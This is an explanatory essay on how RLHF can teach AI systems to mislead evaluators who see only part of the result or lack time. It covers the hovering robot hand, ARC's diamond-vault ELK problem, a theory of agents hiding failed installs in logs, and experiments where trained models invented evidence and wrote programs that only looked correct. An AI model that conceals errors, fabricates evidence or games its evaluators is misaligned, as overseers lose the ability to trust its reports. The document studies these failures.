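The regulator's summary then corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the possible states, given the first message. If two first messages lead to the same probabilities, the same actions are best after both, so storing any difference between them would waste memory. If they lead to different probabilities, some later task calls for different actions, so the summaries have to differ.

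This theorem is much better, but chatbots only loosely meet its assumptions. Training doesn't produce perfect decisions, and a large network doesn't have to store as little as possible. A language model can also usually reread the user's first message when the question arrives, so it doesn't need to store a summary. The result is best read as describing a pressure to build a model, which grows as tasks become more varied and memory becomes scarcer.

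### Working out a model from an agent's choices

An observer can also infer what a system has learned from the point at which it changes its answer. If an experimenter kept the user's first message fixed and gradually raised *c*, the system would at some point switch from the polished answer to the correct one. A switch at *c* = 0.5 would show that the system was acting as if the user had a one-in-three chance of being an expert. Researchers at Google DeepMind have used this kind of switch to prove two theorems about what capable agents must have learned.

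Richens and Everitt (2024) showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible expected score, and a causal model describes which variables affect which others and how strongly. To prove this, they mixed changes in different proportions, found the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches, and worked out the causal model from them. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, except in rare, finely tuned environments. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

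The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its score by changing anything in the environment. Ratings usually break this assumption, because the report changes the baker's beliefs, which determine her rating. The theorem suits a reward model better, since predicting a rating doesn't alter it. A reward model that stayed accurate under a wide range of changes, such as giving the annotators less time or replacing them with experts, would have to contain something like a causal account of where ratings come from. One that is accurate only for ordinary answers and ordinary annotators needn't contain such an account.

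In the later theorem, Richens and colleagues allowed actions to change the environment. They considered agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of up to *n* steps. Whatever the goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable probability. The environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and its probabilities don't change over time. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. An observer can then estimate *P* from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

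√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value. Longer goals reduce the error, so an agent with long enough goals must have learned a lot even if it often fails.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. To apply this to an evaluator, suppose an editor accepts drafts of a certain kind with probability 0.7 and the agent will submit 20 of them. The agent's first action commits it either to "at most *k* acceptances" or to "more than *k*". When *k* is small, a good agent chooses "more than *k*". As *k* rises, it switches to "at most *k*" at 14, the median number of acceptances, and an observer can divide 14 by 20 to recover the 0.7. An agent that sometimes makes the wrong choice switches somewhere near 14, which is why the error in the recovered probability depends on *δ*.

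Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent without a model could have done as well.

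### Agents that care only about the next step

A second theorem in the same paper is more relevant to a chatbot that gets a rating after every answer. It concerns an agent that is perfect at goals requiring a particular result immediately after its first action. Nobody can infer any limits on the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result. Its choices would be equally good in an environment where every action had the same chance of success, and that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues conclude that such agents don't need a world model.

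They still need to know which action is best. In the example of the two readers, a system can average 1 by knowing that experts prefer the correct answer and lay readers the polished one, without knowing that lay readers rate the correct answer 0.5 rather than 0.9. The evaluator model needed to score well on a single rating can consist of only a rule for recognising the kind of reader and the answer each kind prefers.

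*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to proving that the system must at least recognise the reader. In the paper, an agent bets on whether an event will follow a course of action. Two different pasts can lead to the same current observation but call for opposite bets. If the agent's memory is also the same after both, it bets the same way and must do badly in at least one case. Suppose the event has an 80% chance after one past and a 20% chance after the other. An agent that can't distinguish them falls short of the best possible success rate by an average of at least 37.5%, so an agent with a smaller average shortfall must remember which past it had.

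Nayebi's theorem is about bets on future observations and doesn't mention human raters, but it is easily applied to them if the event is "this reader will prefer the polished answer". It also covers conditions that change without any sign in the latest observation. If an expert takes over from a lay reader halfway through a conversation, a system that keeps scoring well has to register the change whenever that change would reverse a confident choice. As with the myopic agents, simple bets show only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi recovers the probabilities themselves by having the agent compare each event with lotteries of many different odds and finding where its preference switches.

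### The evaluator as part of the environment

The environment in these theorems can include a person. Suppose an agent must win the baker's approval for a plan over many meetings, and does so almost as reliably as possible for a wide variety of plans and sequences of steps. If she satisfied the assumptions, the agent's choices would contain enough information to predict how she responds to each thing it might do. This would be true even if the agent were designed without an explicit model of her, because the theorem applies however the agent was built or trained.

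People fit these assumptions poorly, though. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, but once the baker discovers that somebody misled her, nothing the agent does can return her to never having known. Her responses also change as she gains experience, and the agent can't see her beliefs. Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and, if *δ* is below one half, to agents that choose at random. Nayebi requires low regret only on average over the tests, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem requires it for every goal. Both extensions still require broad competence, but a chatbot trained to please its users never has to choose between "at most 13 of my next 20 answers will please her" and "more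 than 13 will". Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

The theorems also don't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes the model. A system could encode an accurate model of the baker without ever comparing two sentences by their likely effect on her.

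A system can also use a model for purposes other than the one it learned the model for. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective without further experience of the environment. A system that has learned what beginners misunderstand so that it can explain things to them therefore has much of what it would need to get them to accept a false claim. Whether it uses the knowledge that way depends largely on what the ratings reward.

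### Looking for evaluator models in language models

An average score is weak evidence that a system models its evaluator unless the score exceeds what the best habit could achieve, and nobody knows that limit outside invented examples. A more direct test is to ask the same question twice, once in a specialist's words and once in a beginner's. A system that changes only its vocabulary is adapting its explanation, while one that changes the facts is behaving like the system in the last row of the table.

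Sycophancy is a borderline case. Wang and colleagues group it with wordiness as a surface feature that training amplifies. Unlike wordiness, however, sycophancy requires the system to detect a user's opinion and adapt its answer to it. The rule "agree with any opinion in the prompt" is about the simplest possible model of an evaluator. It predicts only that users will like to see their own views, which is wrong for anyone who wanted to hear an objection.

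Researchers can also look for an evaluator model inside the network. In the usual method, as Richens and colleagues describe it, they learn a map from the network's internal activity to some feature of the world, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. They then alter the activity and check whether the network behaves as if the feature had changed. For an evaluator model, the feature could be the user's expertise. Reading this from the activity would show little on its own, since the user's vocabulary already reveals it, and Richens and colleagues warn that the knowledge may lie partly in the map instead of the network. If changing the internal estimate from "expert" to "beginner" turned a correct answer into a polished wrong one, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that the system uses the estimate to produce its answer.

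In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues make the bolder claim that training current models on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach them to represent the evaluator as something separate from the task, and that exploiting a score can then grow into deceiving and manipulating whoever is judging. The signs they list include concealed errors and selective compliance. Concealed errors are poor evidence that a system models its evaluator, because a habit of leaving mistakes out of the final summary would look the same and would raise most people's ratings. Selective compliance is better evidence, because a system that follows its instructions only under some conditions must at least detect those conditions.

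## Evaluators who see only part of the result: the robot hand and the guarded diamond

A system can learn to conceal its failures without any model of the person who judges it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning from human preferences*, reports that the robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, adds that the evaluators saw the scene from only one angle.

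This is partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what the system did or caused. It also happens with text whenever a system works out of the user's sight, as with the simulated chatbots, discussed later, that hid failed bookings.

### How the hand learned to hover

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the project's method, an early form of RLHF. Instead of written answers, people compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually chose within three to five seconds. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, its probability that a person prefers the first is

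e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

The robot starts by moving at random, which quite often puts its hand in front of the object but almost never closes its fingers around it. Suppose people prefer a clip of the hand in front of the object to one of the hand somewhere else nine times out of ten. The formula then sets the two rewards ln 9, or about 2.2, apart. If a real grasp looks the same on screen as hovering, people will choose each about half the time, and the formula will give them equal rewards. Hovering therefore gets the same reward as grasping and takes far less skill. Nothing in this process represents the raters' mistake or is designed to cause it.

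The method had two protections against errors, but neither addresses this one. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons during training, which stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But the reward model can predict the ratings perfectly here, and people who see more clips of hovering will approve of those too. The method also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but people who look from the same bad angle all make the same mistake.

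OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. Somebody first had to notice the trick and work out what the raters couldn't see.

### The diamond in the vault

That kind of fix is impossible if nobody can tell that anything is wrong. In December 2021 Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on this harder problem. "Latent knowledge" here means information that a system has but its users can't observe, and people usually call the problem ELK.

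The report's main example is a vault containing a diamond. As *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* summarises it, an AI operates traps and other controls to stop a robber, and the owners check on the diamond through cameras. The robber, or the AI itself, might tamper with the cameras, for example by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. If the owners reward the AI for footage in which the diamond looks safe, a convincing picture earns it the same reward as stopping the robber.

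ARC asks whether the owners can get the truth from the system itself. One part of it, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. To do this well, it may have to keep track of things outside the cameras' view, including the robber and his picture. The owners then train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to work out the answer, and reward it for giving the answer a person would give.

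Two different reporters can do this perfectly. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. The two give identical answers as long as the person would be right, and differ only when the cameras mislead. If the robber has taken the diamond and left a picture of it, and the question is whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

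Mistakes in the training answers make training favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get ten wrong because the footage misleads them. The translator matches 990 of their answers and the simulator matches all 1,000. Removing the ten mistakes would only restore the tie. To favour the translator, the owners need questions that people would ordinarily get wrong but whose right answers the owners know. They can create some of these by tampering with the cameras themselves, but they can't stage a trick that nobody has thought of.

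The simulator may also be easier to learn. The predictor already produces the footage, so the simulator only has to add a model of how people interpret it. The translator has to find what in the predictor's state corresponds to a diamond, and the predictor may not represent the world in terms of diamonds. ARC says the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes both models as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The worry is that a search for any mapping that works will find one that translates only the observations and fills in the rest as a person would.

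This part of the argument is less certain than the claim that the two reporters tie. People are complicated, and for a simple predictor a translation might be easier to learn than a good imitation of human judgement. As predictors get more complex, the simulator should become easier to learn relative to the translator, since the people stay the same. ARC doesn't claim that training would always produce a simulator. It wants a training method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible story in which a method fails counts against that method.

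### Fixes and counterexamples

ARC recommends installing many independent sensors, such as extra cameras, so that a robber would have to fool all of them at once. But it doesn't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find a plan that defeats them all. ARC also considers it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

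Another proposal is to give people a better understanding of the vault, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, so that fewer tricks fool them. The counterexample is a predictor that still understands the vault better than they do. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between what training can build into a network and what people could learn through science they can follow, given similar computing resources. Where the predictor knows things that the better-informed people don't, a reporter that simulates them still gives wrong answers. It gives fewer than before, which might be good enough in practice but not in ARC's worst case.

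ARC's *ELK prize results*, which followed a contest for further ideas, discusses a proposal based on how the two reporters differ. The simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while the translator's answer also depends on what really happened. The owners could therefore reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The counterexample is a reporter that earns this reward by varying its answers at random, which gives the owners no more information about the diamond. The owners want answers that vary with what really happened, but they can't check for that without already knowing what happened.

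The problem still had no general solution in 2024, according to the theoretical paper discussed next. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, EleutherAI's page on its own work on the problem, says that the most common way to find out what a model knows is still to ask it in some form. Dharna and colleagues argued in August 2026 that building systems on large pretrained models hasn't removed the older failures and can make them worse.

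### Hiding failures and proving success

The vault is a thought experiment, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of the result. Let *s* be everything that happens while a system does a task, and let *G*(*s*) be the true value of *s*. The evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which *s* produced it. The average of *G* over that belief is the apparent value, *G*_obs(*s*). Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators usually choose the option with the higher apparent value, with some random error. They prove that if *s* fully determines the observation and there are unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest average apparent value.

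An evaluator can be wrong in either direction:

- The overestimation error is *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*).
- The underestimation error is *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*_obs).

Both definitions compare the trained policy with the policy that has the highest true value. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy has a higher average apparent value and causes more overestimation. In overjustification, it has a lower average true value and causes less underestimation. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave Daniel Filan an example of each in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child whose parents ask him to clean the house might sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He might instead overjustify by repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working, which takes longer and interrupts their television.

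The paper's main theorem is that if RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look the best, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Apparent value minus true value equals overestimation (*E*⁺) minus underestimation (*E*⁻). The chosen policy has a higher average apparent value and a lower average true value than the best policy, so it must have more overestimation on average, less underestimation, or both. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

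The paper's example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software while the user sees only a log. The agent has already installed a graphics driver and can try to install CUDA, a package that runs on top of it. It can record any errors in the log or discard them. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 (because the user dislikes concealment), and not trying 0. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An attempt is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average if the agent records errors, and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 if it hides them.

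If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user has to guess why. Suppose she thinks the agent is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have never tried. She then values the silence at −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible error. Trying and hiding any errors therefore looks worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 to her, and RLHF selects it over the honest attempt. RLHF would select the honest attempt only if she put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, because she would then rate silence below an error message.

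Her guess was reasonable before training but is wrong afterwards, because the trained agent always tries to install CUDA. Silence then always means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value would agree if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this unrealistic.

### When no amount of trust is right

More suspicion doesn't solve the problem in general. In the paper's other example, the agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in it. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success but that the user would rather not see. A success without the long log is worth 5, a success with it 4, a failure −1, and skipping the installation 0. The chance of success is again one half. The table compares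 a suspicious user, who sees a 10% chance that no error message means success, with a trusting user, who puts the chance at 90%.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value to the suspicious user | Apparent value to the trusting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

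With the suspicious user, RLHF chooses the long log. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 0.5 of true value to prevent her from underestimating its performance. With the trusting user, it skips the installation and gets credit for work it never did. RLHF never chooses the default log, which is the best option, at any level of trust. Skipping the installation always produces the silence that might mean success, while attempting it produces silence only half the time and an error message otherwise.

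Lang and colleagues trained small agents on the choices of simulated evaluators and varied the evaluators' beliefs and the penalties. In the CUDA example, the agents switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example they did so with four exceptions. The experiments confirm the algebra in environments with only a few states, but they don't show how often large language models face such choices.

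The word "deceptive" may suggest more than the definition requires. Emmons said his group deliberately made no claim about what goes on inside the agent. The agent doesn't need a model of the evaluator's beliefs; trial and error is enough if it rewards whatever makes those beliefs more favourable. The robot hand fits this description. But because the definition compares every policy with the best possible one, an agent can count as deceptive merely for telling the user less than an ideal agent would. Emmons said the group had considered allowing other comparisons but decided that a badly chosen one could change the meaning too much.

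Filan questioned whether overjustification is always bad, since someone worried about an AI's mistakes might like an agent that makes an effort to keep her informed. Whether the long log is a waste depends on what *G* includes. If the user needs records to find faults later, those records are part of the true value, and a developer who leaves them out of *G* will mistake useful openness for overjustification.

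### Correcting for what the evaluator saw

In all these examples, the developer treats each choice as if the evaluator had seen everything. A developer who knew what the evaluator saw and believed could try to correct for the missing information. Suppose the developer infers from her choices that she values a silent NumPy log at 0.5. If the developer also knows that she believes a silent log follows a quiet success 10% of the time and a skipped installation, worth 0, 90% of the time, then the true value of a quiet success must be 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The developer can then train the agent to use the default log.

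For this calculation, the developer needs a fairly accurate model of the evaluator. If the developer assumes a probability of 20% instead of 10%, a quiet success seems to be worth only 2.5. The default log then seems to be worth 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, less than the 1.5 for the long log, and training produces overjustification again. The correction fails once the assumed probability exceeds 12.5%. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values, provided that knowing those beliefs perfectly would have determined the values. However, the errors in the assumed beliefs may have to be very small when the evaluator considers the truth unlikely.

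In the CUDA example, even a perfect model of the user isn't enough to work out her values. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so her choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks they are equally likely, her choices fit the true values of 10 and 10 no better than they fit 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for a success with errors hidden. An agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors.

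Two accounts of what the evaluator values are indistinguishable if the difference between them averages to zero, under her beliefs, for every observation she could make. (Adding the same constant to every outcome also leaves her choices unchanged, but doesn't affect which policy is best.) The true values can be recovered if no such difference is possible. The NumPy example passes this test because the value of skipping the installation can be determined unambiguously from other logs, which leaves only one unknown in the average. In the paper's notation, **B** turns the values of events into the values of observations, **Γ** turns rewards for single states into values of whole sequences, and the remaining ambiguity is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**.

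Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs in four cases where standard RLHF had chosen a worse policy. It found the best policy in three, but failed in one CUDA case because of the remaining ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the other CUDA case to luck. They also construct an example in which a policy that fits the feedback perfectly, given the evaluator's beliefs, is worse than the one from standard RLHF.

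Knowing a real person's beliefs is much harder. Beliefs differ between evaluators, and nobody who reads the log of a complicated program has a belief about every possible state of the computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them. A developer could also pay for some evaluations in which people see everything and combine them with cheaper, partial ones. Or the evaluator could ask the system about what she didn't see. That would avoid modelling her beliefs, but it requires a solution to ELK.

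The white lines in the robot's scene suggest a more modest approach. OpenAI changed what the raters saw instead of calculating how their mistakes had affected the ratings. Changing the view takes much less knowledge of the evaluator than correcting the ratings afterwards, because the developer only has to know that people misjudge depth in a flat picture, not how often each person does so.

### Values and mistakes

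*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot learn both the evaluator's beliefs and her values by watching her choices, however many there are. The paper describes a person by a reward function *R*, which contains her values, and a planner *p*, which turns values into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the values are.

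A rater might prefer the clip of the hovering hand to one in which the hand visibly fails to grasp the object. She may want the robot to grasp things but have misjudged the depth. She may instead want it to look as if it is grasping, in which case she made no mistake. Or she may always choose the opposite of what she wants, which is for the robot to fail as visibly as possible. All three explanations predict this choice, and suitable versions of them will also make the same predictions about every other choice she makes.

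Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the last account is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, though people would normally dismiss it as absurdly complicated. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, and a program needs only a few more symbols to make both reversals. We therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by preferring simple accounts.

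Some empty accounts are probably simpler than the sensible one, such as the claim that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. The sensible account has to describe her biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part informally and state it as a conjecture. Their result also depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible account takes a single symbol.

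People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone, and that a machine would need some of these too. Lang and colleagues' learner gets its assumptions from its designers, who tell it what the evaluator believes and how her choices depend on her beliefs.

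For the robot hand, a weak assumption would be enough. The developer could show the rater the same attempt from a second angle and let her choose again. If she changed her mind, the developer could assume that the new choice was closer to what she wanted. Her behaviour can't prove this, since she might have preferred the illusion, but few people would object to the assumption. It doesn't help with the vault, where by hypothesis no second angle shows that the diamond is missing.

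## Evaluators short of time: an experiment on misleading answers and its failed replication

Evaluators can also miss errors in material they can see in full, because they don't have time to check it. For example, an annotator might get three minutes to judge a claim about a long story that is open on her screen. She will probably rely on quick signs of quality, such as a confident tone. An experiment published in 2024 seemed to show that RLHF teaches models to exploit such shortcuts in real people. In December 2025, three researchers who had tried to build on the experiment reported serious faults in its set-up.

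### What annotators check

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) tested which faults lower a text's rating. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and they are harder to notice than a refusal because the reader has to look up the facts.

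Asking annotators directly about facts doesn't solve this. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make the models write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the texts themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall and missed more when the text was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), although a correlation can't show which caused the other.

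Those models date from 2023, but later studies describe similar habits. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) skimmed, matched keywords and themselves filled in the gaps in fluent answers. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between answers from models that search the web. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as ones that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a statistical model of the votes).

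By contrast, *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a similar platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and that length influenced them less than half as much as it did users in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges penalised answers whose citations didn't match their own reference lists and preferred fewer citations in total, though longer answers still had a large advantage. Readers can find a mismatched reference list within the answer itself, so this result is compatible with people mainly penalising faults that are easy to check.

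More time may not help much by itself. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent on a claim barely correlated with whether they judged it correctly (0.099). But people chose how long to spend and may have spent longer on harder claims, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that extra time is useless. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

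Experts can miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments.

### Training against hurried judges

These studies show that people can be fooled, but not that training teaches a system to fool them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether it does by having people judge a model's work from before and after RLHF. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could check the evaluators' verdicts.

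The first task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter coding model had to write a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

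Wen and colleagues used three training rewards:

- For the questions, a task-specific reward model imitated people's earlier judgements of similar arguments.
- In a separate run on the questions, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

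The programming reward matched human judgment closely. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts.

For the final evaluation, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about a passage. They had the passage in front of them and 3 minutes per answer, enough time to read less than a fifth of the passage at an ordinary speed. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with 10 minutes for each and the option of running their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

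Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but approval rose in all of them. The table's last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
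| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The table also shows roughly where the extra approval went. The approval rate plus the error rate equals the share of correct outputs plus twice the share that are wrong but approved. If the share of correct outputs didn't change, the share that were wrong but approved rose by half the sum of the changes in the approval and error rates. For the programs, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, so practically all of the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. The same calculation for the task-specific run gives a rise of 10.8 points in wrong but approved answers and a fall of 4.8 points in correct and approved answers.

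Approving bad work is especially harmful if the verdicts are used for training. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that when an automated evaluator approves a failure, it reinforces whatever the system did to fail, whereas rejecting a success mostly slows learning.

The results don't seem to come from a few gullible or lazy evaluators. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific run, 76% in the general run and 90% in the programming run. The last figure is only nine people out of ten, with a borderline p-value of 0.049. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

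### How the wrong answers became convincing

The models also argued for wrong answers before RLHF, but badly. Their invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and they sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, they still often invented evidence or picked it selectively from the passage, but it fitted the conclusion. They defended the same answer throughout, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot.

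After RLHF, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. In one case, a program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

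Training did not involve these evaluators or their tests. It rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and the evaluators also wrote easy tests. A coding model that always wrote programs to handle easy cases would therefore fool most of them, without modelling any particular person. This explanation is simpler than Wen and colleagues' suggestion that the model may have learned to predict the tests people would write.

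Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than before. On the questions, evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and were left unsure. On the programs, their confidence matched the truth better. This comparison suggests that the earlier, larger rise in approval of wrong outputs came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

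A method for detecting deception from a network's internal activity did little better than chance on the misleading programs. The method it was based on had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues conclude that unintended misleading behaviour may differ from the deliberate kind. Another possible explanation is that the network contained no information about which of its programs were wrong.

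### Questions about a story that nobody had read

The experiment's importance depends on whether it used a standard RLHF procedure, as the original paper claims. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Their critique later appeared in the ICLR 2026 blog track, a year after the conference published the original paper.

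They had planned a follow-up study and began by rerunning the question-answering experiment with the general reward model and the original code. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model had already chosen B in 88.5% of cases.

The code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer. GPT-4o labelled the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These are a language model's estimates, but GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the whole story. If 88% is right, a policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would be right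 only 56% of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5).

The reward model was worse off, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story. It therefore couldn't distinguish genuine quotations from invented ones. With these faults, the policy had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model had no sound basis for recognising it. Chandna and colleagues consider both faults major bugs and say the paper never mentions them. An appendix to the paper does list the inputs without the story, but readers would have to notice the omission themselves.

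They then changed three things:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2.
- The policy had to reason before it answered instead of afterwards, and the reward model got more detailed instructions for judging arguments.

With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

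To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new instructions had already removed it, but the researchers didn't test those two changes separately. The missing pattern fits poorly with their statement that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text. Their test for reward hacking also required accuracy to fall, while the broader definition includes cases where reward rises and accuracy stays flat.

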